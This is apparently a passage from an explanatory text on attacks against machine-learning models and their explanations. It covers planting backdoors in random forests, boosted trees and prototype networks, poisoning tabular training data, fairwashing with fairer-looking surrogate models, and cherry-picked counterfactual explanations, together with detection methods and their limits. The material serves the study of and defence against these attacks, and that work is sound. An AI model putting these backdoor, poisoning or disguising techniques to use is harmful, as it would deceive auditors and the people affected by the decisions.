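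They tested this on six datasets, ranging from irises to malware, with 20 randomly generated rules for each. In every case the altered forests gave the chosen output to all the test inputs that carried the trigger, whereas the unaltered forests had given it to between 9 and 56 percent of them. No forest's ordinary accuracy fell by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Single trees did slightly worse. Retraining lowered the iris tree's accuracy by 0.8 points, although editing did not lower it.

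The advantage of editing over adding examples grows with the number of planted rules. With nine rules in a single forest, adding examples produced the chosen output for only 89 percent of triggered inputs on one dataset, while editing still produced it for all of them. But each edited rule can make the trees two levels deeper, and someone may eventually notice the growth.

A reader has little chance of finding the rule in such a forest, because the explanation of a single decision would be 200 paths and a count of votes, and no path would contain the whole trigger. In practice a provider would summarise the forest with a tool such as LIME or SHAP, and attackers have separate methods for misleading those tools. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can control a forest's decisions without reducing its accuracy, but they did not measure what an explanation would reveal. The forest is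 hard to read because of its size, not because of anything the attacker does to it.

Two routine checks gave mixed results. One is pruning, which removes branches that do not improve accuracy on a fresh set of records. Pruning would probably delete the planted tests from the bank's small tree, because fresh applications are unlikely to include a request for exactly 7,777 euros. It failed on the edited forests, where every triggered input still got the chosen output. Huang and colleagues say this is because the planted tests tend to sit above useful branches rather than at the ends of paths. In retrained forests, the rule still worked for at least 89 percent of triggered inputs.

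The other check looks for inputs that the forest handles strangely. One sign is a narrow vote, which is likely if an attacker alters only a bare majority of the trees. Another is a combination of paths unlike any that the training records follow. Both signs separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones very well. But they also flag some ordinary inputs, require access to the whole forest, and help only after someone has used the trigger.

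### How hard it is to get the rule back out

After flagging a strange input, a defender still has to work out which features and values trigger the hidden rule. Huang and colleagues' exact method describes the forest as one long logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver checks whether fixing a single feature at some value forces a particular output whatever the other features are, then whether fixing two does, and so on. The formula's length makes this difficult, because the formula has to cover every combination of paths through all the trees. Three trees with ten paths each have up to 1,000 combinations, and 200 such trees have up to 10²⁰⁰, though many of these are self-contradictory.

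They therefore use a shortcut. They first flag suspicious inputs and record the combination of paths each follows. The solver then searches for changes to at most three features of a training record that would make it follow one of those combinations. They take the most frequent change to be the trigger.

This worked on all six edited forests. The recovered rules contained every planted condition, though two also had one extra. Recovery was less accurate on the retrained forests, where some rules were incomplete and the weakest produced the chosen output only 52 percent of the time. The table compares how long it took to plant a rule and to recover one.

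| Data | Planting by adding examples (seconds) | Extraction afterwards (seconds) | Planting by editing (seconds) | Extraction afterwards (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 0.1 | 5 | 0.06 | 19 |
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 439 | 0.6 | 507 |
| RNA sequences | 383 | 1,276 | 49 | 1,637 |
| Handwritten digits | 15,261 | 23,144 | 1,831 | 31,251 |
| Motor faults | 1,001 | 1,741 | 173 | 1,803 |
| Malware | 1,289 | 12,065 | 489 | 13,378 |

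Extraction always took longer, by a factor that ranged from about 1.5 to about 900. The test also favored the defender, because half of the 100 inputs used for the search carried the trigger. A bank that only suspects a backdoor would not have 50 of the friends' applications available.

Huang and colleagues also argue that extraction is harder in principle than planting. Both of their planting methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that extraction is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

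The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Huang and colleagues turn each clause into a small tree that votes "true" when the clause holds, and they add trees that always vote "false", one fewer than there are clauses. With three clauses, the forest has five trees, and "true" wins only if all three clause trees vote for it. Finding an input for which the forest outputs "true" therefore solves the puzzle.

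NP-completeness alone does not show that the worst cases take exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Even if they can't, the worst-case time could grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

The theorem also concerns the worst forests anyone could build, and its proof relies on a list of suspicious path combinations that includes every possible one. When the list is short, the problem is easy. Each combination sets an allowed range for each feature, so a program only has to count how many of a record's features lie outside their ranges. If the count is three or fewer, changing those features puts the record on that combination. In the experiments, 100 inputs could supply at most 100 combinations, so some of the hours in the table probably reflect the use of a general-purpose solver.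 The hard task is to search a whole forest without having seen a triggered input. For that task, the asymmetry between attacker and defender exists in practice but has not been proven in theory.

### Slipping records into an insurer's data

Editing a model requires access to it, and the method of adding examples requires inspecting the trained trees repeatedly. An outsider may have to add records without seeing how they change the model. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, tested how well that works on insurance data. Several of them work for the German insurer Debeka, and they considered an attack by a dishonest broker or local branch whose records end up in the training data. They compared neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

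The outcome depended far more on the task than on the type of model. One task was to predict the size of customers' health claims from 11,123 training records. In one test, the attackers invented a 20-year-old smoker with diabetes and heart disease who worked as an accountant in York, and gave her a low claim. The trigger was the combination of heart disease, York and accountancy. Adding this one record to the training data halved the claim that both the neural network and the boosted trees predicted for her.

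That might only show that the models had memorised her. Kühlem and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 20 other customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other respects. The median prediction for them also fell after only a few added records, while the models' overall error hardly changed.

The other task was to detect fraudulent car insurance claims, and here the attack mostly failed. The attackers added up to 1,000 records to a training set of 12,335, trying to get a fraudulent claim accepted as honest. In most cases they needed at least 200 identical copies before the model accepted even the copied claim. The exception was a neural network that accepted it after 40 copies. The pattern in that case included a misspelling of Mercedes that appeared only three times in the training data. Even then, the network needed more than 200 copies before it reliably accepted other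 claims with the same pattern, and the boosted trees needed even more.

Two hundred identical claims would look suspicious, so the attackers also tried claims that varied in everything except the trigger. These had almost no effect on the boosted trees, and only one of the three patterns worked on the neural network, unreliably. In this study, boosted trees therefore resisted the attack better than a neural network, but only in fraud detection.

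Kühlem and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the tasks. The health data contained rare values of influential features, which make good triggers. The fraud models had been tuned to miss as few frauds as possible. They caught about 96 percent of frauds, but only about 12 percent of the claims they flagged were fraudulent, so an attacker had to shift a prediction a long way to get a claim accepted. Complexity also mattered, at least for boosted trees, where larger models are harder to read and were also easier to corrupt. Smaller versions of the health model resisted the attack better, and a much more complex version of the fraud model resisted it far less.

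The trigger also has to be true of the person who uses it. A customer can misstate her weight by a few kilos, but if she claims to live in York when she doesn't, the insurer can void the contract. The broker therefore has to know in advance which group of customers he wants to favour.

### CatBack and the case for less optimism

A year later, *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) got much stronger results against boosted trees. Earlier attacks on tabular data had mostly altered only numerical columns, because an attacker can't add a small amount to "married" or "accountant". CatBack first turns every category into a number based on how often it occurs. It then trains a neural network on the converted table and calculates one set of adjustments, covering all the columns, that pushes the network towards the output the attacker wants. The attacker applies these adjustments to a small share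 of the training records, relabels them, and turns the numbers back into categories. The victim receives what looks like an ordinary table and trains a model of their choice on it.

The attack transferred well to boosted trees, even though the attackers had calculated the adjustments on a neural network. They used five public datasets, including census incomes, bank marketing and credit card fraud. When they altered 1 percent of the records, between 94 and 100 percent of triggered inputs got the chosen output, and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. When they had only a tenth of the data and altered 2 percent of the records, they still succeeded at least 83 percent of the time against boosted trees. The attack also succeeded in at least 97 percent of cases on Google's commercial AutoML service, which gave no warning.

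These figures conflict with the insurance study less than they appear to. One percent of the census training data is about 260 records, more than the 200 that were usually enough to affect the fraud models. The larger difference is that CatBack assumes an attacker who holds the training data and can rewrite existing records, while the insurance attackers could only add new ones. CatBack's mathematics was not the deciding factor for boosted trees. Tajalli and colleagues also ran a simpler attack that wrote random but permitted values into a few columns, and at 2 percent it worked about as well on those models as CatBack did.

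The trigger is also less practical than one would expect from the success rates. It can alter any column, and the columns it altered in the census data included race and family relationship. A loan applicant cannot change those on request, so the attack suits someone who controls the records both during training and when the model makes its decisions. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that their field has no accepted measure of how noticeable such a change is to a person reading the table.

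Their tests of defences also have a gap. Most established methods look inside neural networks, and Tajalli and colleagues ran these only on neural networks, where they usually failed. Two general methods for spotting unusual records did no better. In the census data, one found none of the 520 altered records, and the other found 94 but also flagged more than 14,000 clean ones. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' success with strange inputs, because they examined the routes inputs took through the forest, whereas these two methods looked only at the table.

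Retraining on newer data may gradually remove a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the population by shifting a quarter of the columns, then retrained two kinds of neural network on data that included the change. The attack's success rate fell to between 19 and 24 percent for one kind but stayed above 91 percent for the other. An insurer that retrains its models every year might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it could not rely on this.

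Both studies show how an attacker can get the decision he wants from a kind of model that banks and insurers often use. Neither looked at explanations, and the attacker would still need a way to make the reasons look right. Researchers have directly attacked some neural networks that produce their own explanations.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network justifies a label by resemblance. Shown a photograph of a bird, it may point to the head and display a stored picture of a similar head from a known species. It works in four steps:

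1. An ordinary neural network converts the patches of the photograph into lists of numbers.
2. The model compares these lists with the stored lists for its prototypes, which usually come from patches of training pictures.
3. Each comparison gives a similarity score.
4. A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species, much as a scorecard adds up points.

The user sees the matching patches side by side and can judge whether they look alike. But the model compares the numbers that represent them, and those numbers can be similar even when the patches don't look alike to anyone.

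Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, exploited that difference. They trained a network called ProtoViT to recognise bird species, then replaced every stored bird patch with the car patch whose numbers were closest. They then briefly adjusted the network to compensate for the resulting errors. Accuracy fell from 87.2 to 85.7 percent in the best of three versions, and from 86.1 to 83.6 percent and 84.5 to 77.8 percent in the other two. One of the altered networks identified a small seabird, the least auklet, largely because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

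Nobody would accept a headlight as evidence about a seabird, so this experiment is a demonstration rather than a usable deception. It shows that a network can make correct decisions with prototypes unrelated to the subject, so good accuracy does not show that the explanation is sound. A version with bird prototypes is more worrying, because most users would find a patch of some other bird reasonable. When Baniecki and Biecek used photographs of 13 bird species that the network had never learned to recognise, accuracy was between 79.7 and 85.6 percent.

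Swapping the prototypes is meant to change the reasons without changing the decisions. Baniecki and Biecek also attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network that doesn't tie its prototypes to stored patches, in a way that changes both. The network classified medical images, labeling skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trigger was a small pattern in one corner of the image. They copied each training image, added the trigger to the copy and swapped its label, then trained the network further on both versions.

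The attackers could set the second goal of the extra training in two ways. In the disguising attack, they penalised the network if its internal numbers for the triggered picture differed from those for the original, so that the explanation would stay almost the same while the diagnosis changed. In what they call a red herring attack, they dropped that penalty so that the explanation could include new evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Vadillo and colleagues described the same two options for an outside attacker.

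| Attack and images | Triggered pictures with a changed diagnosis | Loss of ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising, skin lesions | 82 to 91% | 0.1 to 4.8 |
| Disguising, X-rays | 75 to 84% | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| Red herring, skin lesions | 89 to 97% | 0 to 1.2 |
| Red herring, X-rays | 78 to 96% | 0.4 to 6.4 |

The ranges cover three underlying networks. The newest, ConvNeXt, was the easiest to attack and lost the least accuracy. A hospital that tested its model regularly might notice a loss of five or six points, but probably not a tenth of a point.

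The disguise can't be perfect, because PIP-Net computes its diagnosis from the prototypes it finds, so at least one prototype has to change for the diagnosis to change. In the successful examples, a single new prototype changed the diagnosis, and the network marked it on an ordinary part of the picture instead of on the trigger. This is possible because the numbers for one patch can also carry information about the rest of the picture, so a pattern in the corner can affect a match near the centre. The box on the screen marks where the network found the match, even if a pattern elsewhere caused it.

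With certain trigger patterns or corners, the diagnosis stayed the same or the network marked the trigger itself as evidence, which exposed the attack. Baniecki and Biecek judged the disguises by looking at examples themselves and by measuring how far the internal numbers had moved. They did not show the pictures to doctors, so the success rates measure how often diagnoses changed, not how often people were deceived.

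Inspecting the prototypes in advance does not help much. A hospital could look at the pictures that best match each prototype, but its reference pictures would not contain the trigger, so nothing unusual would show up. PIP-Net's designers also intended it to abstain when a picture was unlike anything in its training. In Baniecki and Biecek's tests it never did, and the medical networks accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that an existing method for correcting prototypes with human feedback might serve as a defence, though they did not test it. For secure uses, they mainly recommend a different design.

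### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model explains its decisions with a list of scores for named concepts. To identify a bird, it first scores the picture for concepts such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", then predicts the species from those scores alone. People have labelled the concepts in the training pictures, so the model learns to detect each one separately. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a straight beak for a hooked one can correct the score and see whether the species changes.

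Baniecki and Biecek give two reasons to expect this design to be safer. An attacker can't replace "hooked beak" with a headlight, because the labels tie each concept to its meaning. A false score is also easier to spot than a misplaced box, since anyone can compare the word with the picture. They did not test these expectations by attacking a concept model. They also see a likely weak point in newer versions that generate the concepts automatically to avoid the burden of human labelling. An attacker who could influence that step would control which concepts every explanation can use.

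They wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied backdoors in concept models, but Lai and colleagues had published such an attack the year before, in *CAT*. The attack places its trigger among the concepts instead of in the picture. The attacker gives some training examples a particular combination of concept values and the label he wants, and the model learns to connect the two. An extended version chooses the concepts by how they correlate with the label, to make the trigger effective and inconspicuous. Lai and colleagues found that the altered models remained accurate on clean data.

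The attack works despite both reasons for optimism, because every concept can keep its proper meaning and every score can be correct. Suppose a skin cancer model returns "benign" and lists pale skin, fine hair and an irregular border. A doctor can confirm all three in the photograph, but she can't tell from the list that an attacker has trained the model to treat pale skin and fine hair together as proof that a lesion is harmless. If the model's last step is a weighted sum, she could discover this from the weights, because skin tone and hair would count for more than the border. She can't do that if the hospital shows her only the list of concepts.

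## Showing a fairer surrogate model in place of the real one

The nightclub's invented trees work only if visitors don't compare them. If fifty people complain together and demand one explanation for all their cases, the club needs a single model that matches most of its decisions and looks fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a computer can search for such a model.

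A provider looks for an interpretable surrogate that mostly makes the same decisions as its real model but scores better on some measure of fairness. This search is called rationalization. The provider then presents the surrogate as a description of the real model, which creates the false impression that the real model's decisions are fair. Creating this impression is called fairwashing.

A provider can prepare one surrogate for a whole group of complainants or a separate one for each person. A group surrogate has to fit everyone's decisions, so it will usually get some wrong. An individual surrogate only has to match one person's decision and look fair among similar people, so it resembles the public relations attack, in which the invented model's output always matches the decision it explains.

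### Demographic parity

Aïvodji and colleagues mainly measure fairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to give favourable decisions to two groups at the same rate. If ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision and s marks the group a person belongs to, the model's unfairness is

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Of the nightclub's 100 visitors, 75 are under 60 and 25 are older. The real tree admits 30 of the younger visitors (40 percent) and 5 of the older ones (20 percent), so its unfairness is 0.20. The table compares this tree with three models the club might show instead.

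| Model | Admits under 60 | Admits 60 or over | Unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tree | 30 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Tree for visitors under 60 | 30 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0 | 95% |
| Tree for visitors of 60 and over | 15 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0 | 85% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 0 | 65% |

The tree for visitors under 60 would suit the club well because it scores zero for unfairness and gets only five decisions wrong. But a score of zero can mean very little, since a model that refuses everyone also scores zero and still matches 65 of the club's 100 decisions.

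Demographic parity differs from Le Merrer and Trédan's standard, which forbids any use of the concealed features, so a surrogate can meet one and fail the other. If older visitors wore fewer disguises, a tree that ignored age would still admit them less often. A model could also use age to equalize admission rates across age groups.

### How LaundryML searches

Aïvodji and colleagues built a program called LaundryML, which searches for rule lists. It gives each candidate list a penalty and prefers the lowest:

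(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

The error is one minus the list's fidelity, and the length is the number of rules before the default. The provider chooses β, between 0 and 1, to set how heavily fairness is weighted relative to fidelity, and λ to discourage long lists.

Written as rule lists, the club's real tree needs three rules and the tree for visitors under 60 needs two. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, the real tree's penalty is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 3 = 0.035 and the other tree's is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 2 = 0.055, so the search selects the real tree. With β = 0.5, the penalties are 0.115 and 0.035, so it selects the other, fairer-looking tree. The two penalties are equal at β = 0.18.

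LaundryML uses a modified version of CORELS, the method behind the reoffending lists described earlier, to find the list with the lowest penalty. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. It abandons a partial list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best complete list found so far, so it doesn't have to try most of the possibilities.

A provider wants a choice of lists, because the one with the lowest penalty may look odd or mention something awkward. LaundryML therefore produces many:

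1. Label every complainant's record with the real model's decision.
2. Find the list with the lowest penalty.
3. For each condition in that list, forbid the condition and search again. Put the results in a queue.
4. Take the best list from the queue, add it to the collection, and repeat step 3 with it.
5. Stop after a set number of lists, which was 50 in the experiments.

If the best list for the club used disguises and pink socks, the program would next find the best list that doesn't mention disguises and the best one that doesn't mention socks. The provider can then pick whichever list is most convenient. For the group experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues ran the program with 12 combinations of β and λ. They kept the lists with at most half the real model's unfairness and, from those, chose the one with the highest fidelity.

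Almost the same search can be used honestly, to find a fair model for making decisions. In *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019) trained rule lists on people's actual outcomes instead of another model's decisions, and accepted only lists below a limit on unfairness. One of their lists predicts a high income for anyone with large capital gains, then a low income for anyone else who is single, and then considers education and type of employer. A provider could make its decisions with such a list, but in fairwashing it has a fairer model and uses it only for display.

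### Results for groups and individuals

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two public datasets, using a random forest as the real model on both. Adult Income holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. ProPublica Recidivism holds 6,167 records of offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The concealed features were sex and race.

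On Adult Income, the chosen list had a fidelity of 0.908 and reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. On ProPublica Recidivism, fidelity was 0.748 and unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080.

They then ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output. Sex ranked second in the real model for Adult Income and last in the surrogate. Race fell from fifth to thirteenth on the Florida data. An auditor who applied a sound tool to the surrogate would therefore get accurate results for the surrogate but be misled about the real model. However, the ranking adds little to the other results, because a short rule list leaves out most of the available inputs, and those inputs cannot influence its output.

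The experiments on individual complaints covered 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had put in the low-income class and 285 Black defendants whom the Florida model had classed unfavourably. Each person's neighbourhood, meaning the most similar tenth of the group, had an unfairness above 0.05. LaundryML generated up to 50 rule lists from each person's neighbourhood, and the provider needed only one that gave that person's real decision. LaundryML found one for all the defendants. On Adult Income, it found one for 92.9 percent of the women with β = 0.1 and for all of them with β = 0.9, when the chosen lists had no unfairness.

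Putting less weight on agreement made agreement more common, probably because a list with no rules predicts low income for everyone. Such a list has no unfairness and agrees with the real model on every woman who received that prediction. Suppose the real model also predicts low income for 85 percent of a woman's neighbours. With β = 0.9 and λ = 0.005, the empty list's penalty is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. A one-rule list that matched the real model perfectly would have a lower penalty only if its unfairness were below about 0.011. The criterion for success did not exclude empty lists, so the 100 percent figure does not mean that every woman would have received a useful explanation.

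*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) set a stricter standard for individual explanations. Each had to name at most two or three facts about the defendant, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, and be checkable against public records. An explanation passed if past defendants with the same facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general. The simulated provider tried every combination of facts and kept those that passed, some of which would pass by chance.

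In 846 of 1,235 test cases (68 percent), there was a valid explanation for either decision, so the provider could defend whichever it chose. Zhou and Joachims also simulated a system that ranked defendants by race alone. The provider could defend 88 percent of its decisions without mentioning race, compared with 91 percent for the risk scores courts had used. These explanations are single statements rather than surrogate models, but they support the main claim about individuals better than LaundryML's results do, because an explanation that fits everyone would fail the test.

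### How soon an auditor would notice

A fidelity of 0.748 means that the surrogate disagrees with the real model on about one decision in four. Anyone can apply a short rule list by hand, so about 25 of every 100 complainants would find that the list gives a different decision from the one they received.

An auditor who compares n randomly chosen decisions with the surrogate will see at least one contradiction with probability 1 − fⁿ, where f is the fidelity.

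| | Adult Income (f = 0.908) | ProPublica Recidivism (f = 0.748) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of decisions up to the first contradiction | 11 | 4 |
| Chance of a contradiction in 10 decisions | 62% | 95% |
| Chance of a contradiction in 20 decisions | 85% | 99.7% |

A provider that claims the surrogate is its real model will soon be caught. Calling it a simplified summary is much safer, because honest summaries also contradict the real model.

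Most of these contradictions probably had nothing to do with fairwashing. In the Florida experiment, unfairness fell by 0.09. A surrogate could achieve that by copying the real model except for 9 percent of the decisions in one of the two groups. Changing them in the smaller group would affect at most 4.5 percent of all decisions, yet the actual surrogate contradicted the real model on 25 percent. On Adult Income, the corresponding figures are 3.6 and 9 percent. The remaining contradictions most likely arose because a few rules cannot reproduce a random forest.

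An auditor would therefore have to show that the surrogate makes more errors than an honest one would. If an honest surrogate agreed with the real model 85 percent of the time and a fairwashed one 81 percent, she would need to compare about 500 decisions for an 80 percent chance of telling them apart with the usual statistical test. She would also need to know the honest surrogate's agreement rate, which depends on the data, the real model and the kind of surrogate.

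### New people and updated models

The surrogate may also be vulnerable because the provider fits it to particular complainants. In the first experiments, its fidelity was slightly lower for other people, so an auditor might expose it by testing it on a second group.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this would rarely work. They used four datasets and four kinds of real model. For each of 300 limits on unfairness, they looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity that stayed within the limit, rather than adding up penalties. Some surrogates were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does.

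With unfairness at least halved, the logistic regressions agreed with the real model in more than 92 percent of cases on Adult Income, 96 percent on Portuguese bank marketing data, 81 percent on the Florida data and 90 percent on Taiwanese credit card data. These figures were only slightly below the fidelity of surrogates with no limit on unfairness. The credit card result is the least impressive because the real models' gap between men and women was only two or three percentage points. Logistic regressions can match a complex model more closely than a short rule list can, partly because they can use dozens of inputs, but this also makes them harder to read.

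The surrogates did nearly as well on people whose data the provider had not used to build them. Some lost enough fidelity for an auditor to notice, but most did not.

Aïvodji and colleagues also considered a provider that replaces its real model and keeps showing the old surrogate. In 95 percent of cases on Adult Income, one surrogate agreed with the neural network it explained. It agreed with three other kinds of model in 93 to 95 percent of cases. Models trained for the same task often make the same decisions, so this agreement is not very surprising. Some surrogates did not transfer within the required limit on unfairness. But a provider can often reuse a false explanation after updating its model, so an auditor can't rely on the update to expose it.

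They concluded that fidelity is a poor test, and proposed measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates above a given fidelity. A wide range means that the provider had many fairer-looking surrogates to choose from. The range was wider on Adult Income than on the Florida data, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. An auditor can use the range to judge how far to trust a surrogate's apparent fairness, but not to determine whether the provider took advantage of the choice.

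### Errors that fall on one group

The average fidelity does not reveal which visitors the tree gets wrong. If the club shows the tree for visitors under 60, all five errors concern disguised people of 60 or over, who make up a fifth of the older visitors.

A surrogate can't look fairer than the real model without some imbalance of this kind. Suppose each person scores +1 if the surrogate approves them but the real model refused them, −1 if the surrogate refuses them but the real model approved them, and 0 if the two agree. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the difference between two groups' average scores equals the change in the gap between their approval rates. Older visitors average 5/25 = 0.20 and younger ones average 0, so the difference is 0.20, which is the whole gap the club wanted to hide.

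In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned the imbalance into a detector called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs the complainants' records, their real decisions and the ability to run the surrogate. For each group she calculates two rates:

- T, the share of people approved by the real model whom the surrogate also approves;
- F, the share of people refused by the real model whom the surrogate approves.

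At the club, T is 100 percent for both age groups. F is 0 for younger visitors and 25 percent for older ones, because the surrogate admits 5 of the 20 older visitors the club refused. The detector combines these rates and their complements into one score with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

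The threshold can't simply be zero, and a fairer appearance alone proves nothing. Shamsabadi and colleagues showed that an imperfect surrogate hides some unfairness even when its error rates are identical for both groups. If the real model approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves pT + (1 − p)F. With the same T and F in both groups, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

surrogate's gap = real gap × (T − F)

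With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a real gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16, though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

Fairwashing clearly raised the score in some experiments. For a decision tree explaining a random forest on the Florida data, halving the surrogate's unfairness quadrupled the score. But scores varied a lot between runs with different random splits of the data. On the bank marketing data, the average score for the same pair of models was 0.048 with mild fairwashing and 0.054 with strong fairwashing, a smaller difference than the usual variation between runs.

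Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a provider that knows about the detector and searches for the fairest-looking surrogate that stays under its threshold. On the Florida data, one real model had an unfairness of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could hide all of it. With a threshold of 0.1, the best surrogate still showed an unfairness of 0.107, so the provider could hide only about half.

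However, the stricter threshold of 0.1 would probably flag about half of the surrogates with only mild fairwashing, because these scored 0.101 on average for the same kinds of model on the same data. An auditor who accused every provider above the threshold would accuse some whose surrogates were barely misleading.

### When the imbalance is innocent

Surrogates built honestly also make more errors about some groups than others. Balagopalan and colleagues built surrogates for real models on four datasets without trying to make anything look fair, and fidelity differed between groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. For decision trees on Adult Income, the difference between men and women was 3.4 points with one real model and 4.5 with another. Giving each group an equal number of training examples did not reliably remove such differences. A provider accused of fairwashing could cite these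 results in its defence.

The direction of the errors is better evidence than their number. In the honest surrogates, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out within each group. The difference between the groups' average signed errors was at most 1.1 points on Adult Income and 1.4 on the Florida data, whereas LaundryML had lowered the apparent unfairness by 7.2 and 9 points. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different real models and surrogates. The signed difference also varies with the data, and it reached 4.9 points for an honest decision tree that predicted bar exam passes from law school records. An auditor would do best to build several honest surrogates for the case at hand and check whether the provider's surrogate falls outside their range.

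Zhou and Joachims had the same difficulty when they pooled individual explanations. Sufficiency, the measure applied earlier to the bouncer's explanations, averaged 67 percent for the real risk scores and 61 percent for the system that ranked defendants by race. Both figures are low because explanations with so few facts can't capture a complicated decision. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold for distinguishing malice from simplification.

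The result was much clearer when the auditor wrote her own explanations and was allowed to mention race. Sufficiency rose from 62 to 92 percent for the racist system, but only from 67 to 69 percent for the real scores. This test doesn't use the provider's explanations.

Fairwashing has a similar weakness. The nightclub admits 30 of 75 younger visitors and 5 of 25 older ones, so an auditor who knows everyone's age and real decision can calculate the unfairness of 0.20 directly, whatever tree the club shows her. The surrogate can mislead her only if she uses it to measure fairness or lacks a representative sample of decisions. Complainants are not a representative sample, because people who got what they wanted seldom complain. The experiments avoided this problem by drawing the "complainants" at random from the whole dataset.

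No detection method can eliminate fairwashing in general, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a study of providers that choose which true explanations to give.

All these checks also assume that the auditor has genuine decisions. If she has to request them from the provider, the provider could answer with the surrogate during the audit, and fidelity would appear perfect. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, make this deception riskier by requiring the provider to label a large set of records without learning which ones the auditor will use. The provider then has to falsify far more answers to hide its unfairness, and somebody may later compare any of them with a real decision.

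## Explanations that are true but chosen to conceal

A surrogate that looks fairer than the real model has to get some decisions wrong, and an auditor can look for those errors. A provider can avoid these errors by giving only true explanations of its real model. One decision usually has many true explanations, so the provider can choose one that leaves out whatever it wants to hide.

### Several true answers for one applicant

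A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's record that would have altered the decision, such as "if you had earned 5,000 euros more, you would have got the loan". A program finds it by trying altered copies of the record until the decision changes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe this as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them. The method takes little computation and works on any model, and people can read the explanations without technical knowledge.

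The method would not help Mr Smith's bank as described so far. The bank refuses everyone over 60, so every true counterfactual for him involves being younger. But suppose the bank replaces that rule with a scorecard. It awards one point for every 1,000 euros of income and 20 for a clean repayment record, and deducts one for every 1,000 euros of debt and 15 for being over 60. Approval requires 40 points. Mr Smith earns 28,000 euros, owes 5,000 and has never missed a payment, so he scores 28 and is refused. At least three statements are then true:

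- If he were 60, he would have got the loan.
- If he earned 12,000 euros more, he would have got the loan.
- If he paid off his debt and earned 7,000 euros more, he would have got the loan.

Which change is smallest depends on how the bank weighs three years against 12,000 euros. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that features measured on different scales have no natural common unit, so somebody has to choose one.

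If the bank sends the second statement, Mr Smith learns something accurate about the real model, but not that his age was the reason he didn't get the loan. Other customers can't contradict the statement either, because it concerns only an altered version of Mr Smith's own record. It remains true even if a 40-year-old with the same finances gets a loan. The nightclub's "we do not admit disguised people", by contrast, was a claim about everyone in disguise.

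### Defining and detecting cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* formally defines this practice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues start with all the explanations that a provider's models and methods could return for a person x. A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, for example by how few entries it changes. Sorting by score, with a fixed rule for ties, gives each explanation a rank. The provider has cherry-picked if it sends an explanation whose rank is greater than 1, meaning it withheld one that was better by its own standard.

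In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job. Its program finds five counterfactuals. The distances in the table come from rescaling income and age to run from 0 to 1 and counting a change of sex or job type as 1.

| What would have got her the loan | Entries changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earning 28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
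| Earning 26,000, having a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Earning 35,000, being a man and being 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Earning 30,000, having a permanent job and being 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Earning 30,000, being a man, having a permanent job and being 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

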